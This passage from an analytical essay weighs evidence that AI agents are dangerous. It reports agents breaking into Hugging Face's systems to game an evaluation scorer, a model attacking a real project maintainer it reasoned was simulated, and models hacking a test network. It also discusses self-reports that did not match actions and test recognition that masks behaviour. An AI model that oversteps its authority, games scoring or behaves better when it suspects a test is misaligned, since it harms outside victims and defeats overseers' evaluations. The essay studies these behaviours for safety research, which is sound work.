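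After about four additions of information, the model usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed. Adding a section that told it not to attack worked much better, though it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

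If a false belief had caused the attack, correcting the belief should have made attacks less common. The researchers think the model may instead have used motivated reasoning, accepting bad arguments for a conclusion that let it carry on. They identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about the maintainer, all supporting the view that the maintainer was simulated. For example, the model often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. A model in a hacking exercise has some reason to expect simulated people, so the one-sided errors alone would not prove much.

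The replays are limited evidence because they were simulations. The researchers falsely told the model that the maintainer was real. A model that suspected the deception might answer their questions at face value and still see no harm in continuing. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment's results because it recognised the simulation too often.

Six of the seven models in the comparison often attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that attacking would cause real harm. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it was more likely to suspect an alignment test. Anthropic and AISI disagree about how much of the improvement in newer models comes from better training and how much from recognising tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).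 An improvement that depends on recognising tests might not carry over to ordinary use.

### A dangerous ability measured directly

AISI's December results measure what models can do when told to attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network, the hardest AISI has built, with stronger security than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it without human help in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

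Twelve successes in 12 runs is a small sample, but it is informative because a model with a true success rate below 78% would have a perfect record less than 5% of the time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. As recently as April, the best result was a first success against a small, weakly defended network.

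Carlsmith lists hacking as an ability that brings real power, so here we don't have to guess how skill at chess or mathematics might carry over. But it's unclear how much the test conditions helped. The models' safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models a head start. A real company might have noticed the intruder and locked it out.

The Hugging Face attack provides some evidence that a model may be dangerous in a group even if it fails a test alone. One of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every run at Zero Energy. Hugging Face locked the agents out only after they had spread through its systems. METR believes that the agents on the message board achieved things together that one agent of similar ability probably could not have.

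### Comparing the cases on the four notions

| | Hugging Face | Mythos 5 | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | broke into a real company, but found no general way to fool the scorer | planned and attempted an attack on a real project, which failed | broke into a well-protected network reliably, with nobody defending it |
| Generality | combined hacking with organising hundreds of agents | combined hacking with pressure on a person | little evidence beyond hacking |
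| Goal-directedness | pursued a passing score for days by many routes | continued despite information about harm, but usually stopped when told to | pursued an assigned target for hours |
| Situational awareness | knew about the evaluation and its limits, but misjudged the scoring | recognised a real website but treated its users as simulated | not tested |

The incident is stronger evidence of generality than another benchmark result would be, because nobody had prepared a task that involved organising several hundred other agents. Delegating and building coalitions are also on the LessWrong list of strategic abilities. But the agents were mostly copies of one model with similar aims, which makes cooperation much easier. The incident does not show that they could have won over people or agents with different aims.

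In all three cases, agents worked around obstacles, and people had set the original target. The cases don't show whether any of these models has an aim that it would bring to an unrelated job. The Mythos 5 replays suggest that instructions still control much of what the model does, since an explicit prohibition stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. The model seems to lack a tendency to stop for reasons that nobody has given as an instruction.

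Situational awareness did not make the agents safer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face often knew they were exceeding their authority, and they used their beliefs about the evaluation to plan their cheating. Those beliefs were dangerous even though some were wrong. If the agents had understood the scoring correctly, they could have cheated quietly without attacking Hugging Face.

### The case for scepticism

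In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, mostly from AISI, had warned against reading too much into this kind of evidence. They compared research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of unwanted goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. Enthusiasts thought she had invented a name for it, but she may only have been signing that she saw water and a bird. Recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, later suggested that many of his signs imitated his trainers.

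Summerfield and colleagues think that research on scheming relies too much on striking anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, and describes models in language that assumes they have humanlike intentions. They also want clearer theories of what scheming is. Their criticisms apply much more to some of the three cases than to others.

AISI also counted how often incidents like the fake accounts happened. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* reports that AISI ran the challenge 122 times across several models, and that agents took unsanctioned action against real targets in ten runs. If Anthropic's 43 runs are part of that total, the rate was 21% for Mythos 5 and about 1% for the other models together. Some of the other models may have been too weak to get that far.

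Incident rates from one setting don't carry over to others. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found only four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to do so. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access during a hacking test found three incidents, or about two per 100,000. The sceptics are right that a few incidents don't reveal a general rate, but the evidence now includes counts from large searches as well as individual stories. METR has urged companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst, according to the news site The Decoder. Doing so would help establish how common incidents are.

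Missing controls are a serious problem for the Hugging Face case. OpenAI has deactivated the main model, so METR could not rerun it with solvable tasks or without a message board. One researcher noted that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain why they accepted assignments so readily. The Mythos 5 replays come much closer to what Summerfield and colleagues asked for, because they change one kind of information and keep the rest of the situation the same. Zero Energy needs fewer controls, because a model that breaks into a network can do so whatever its reasons, though it would be useful to see the result without the head start.

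METR writes that agents expressed "great excitement" and made "altruistic" choices. Without the psychology, one can still say that about 700 agents attacked a company's computers, and that many had written that this was out of bounds. The attack by 700 agents is a firmer finding than claims about motive, such as the claim that 97 out of 100 wanted to learn about the scorer. Those claims depend on what the agents wrote, as classified by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, and METR had no time to check the classifications in detail. METR also suspects that Sol may have made the agents seem better coordinated and less deceptive than they were. In the Mythos 5 replays, the model's statements about the attack were a poor guide to what it did.

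The three cases also exaggerate the danger from public products, because the developers' cyber classifiers, which detect and block hacking, were off. METR thinks these filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions at Hugging Face. The cases exaggerate the danger less for models that a company runs internally without the filters, as OpenAI was doing. Switching the filters off lets a model do more, but it doesn't give the model a new inclination to attack.

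More importantly, people had told all these agents to hack something. AISI accepts that its own design choices "enabled the behaviour" to some degree. An agent already breaking into one computer may be much more willing to break into another than an agent doing someone's accounts would be. The first two cases are good evidence that agents with permission to attack one target will sometimes attack others, but only weak evidence about agents with no such permission. In Zero Energy, the instruction to attack fully explains the models' willingness to do so, since an obedient and harmless system would have done the same.

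### Which observations separate dangerous agents from harmless ones

The exact order is uncertain, but judged by their likelihood ratios, the main kinds of evidence seem to rank roughly as follows, from most to least informative:

1. **An aim that outlasts the task.** An agent keeps gathering resources or resists shutdown after its job is over or its instructions have changed. A harmless system would have almost no reason to do this. None of the three cases shows it.
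2. **Breaches of known limits in controlled comparisons.** The Mythos 5 replays are the best example. Varying what the model knows helps to rule out honest mistakes, although a model that recognises the simulation can still confuse the result.
3. **Breaches of limits in uncontrolled incidents.** The Hugging Face attack had real victims, so nobody can dismiss it as role-play. But impossible tasks, the message board and training to cooperate may each explain part of it.
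4. **Direct tests of dangerous abilities.** Zero Energy shows what a model could do if it tried. Obedient models pass such tests too.
5. **Broad learning, long tasks and recognition of tests.** A dangerous general agent would need most of these abilities, but developers want their harmless products to have the first two, and the third tends to come with broad training.
6. **What a model says it would do.** Mythos 5 often gave the right answer about an attack that it went on to carry out. A dangerous agent would also have a reason to give reassuring answers.
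7. **Superhuman results in a single field.** A famous theorem tells us a little about a general-purpose model. A win at Go tells us almost nothing once we know that the winner can only play Go.

The order would be different if the aim were to rule danger out. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of a group of strong systems are dangerous. A hard hacking test might be one that 95% of the dangerous systems and 50% of the harmless ones would pass. Passing raises the probability of danger only from 10% to 17%, but failing lowers it to about 1%. (The Hugging Face attack is a reason to run such tests on groups of agents as well as single ones.)

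Suppose that 60% of dangerous systems and 5% of harmless ones would breach their limits in a controlled test. A breach would raise the probability that a system is dangerous from 10% to 57%, while good behaviour would lower it to between 4% and 5%. If dangerous systems often recognised the test and only 20% of them breached their limits, good behaviour would lower the probability only to about 9%. Opus 5.5 did not attack in the replays, but it may have suspected that it was in one, so it is hard to know how reassuring its behaviour is.
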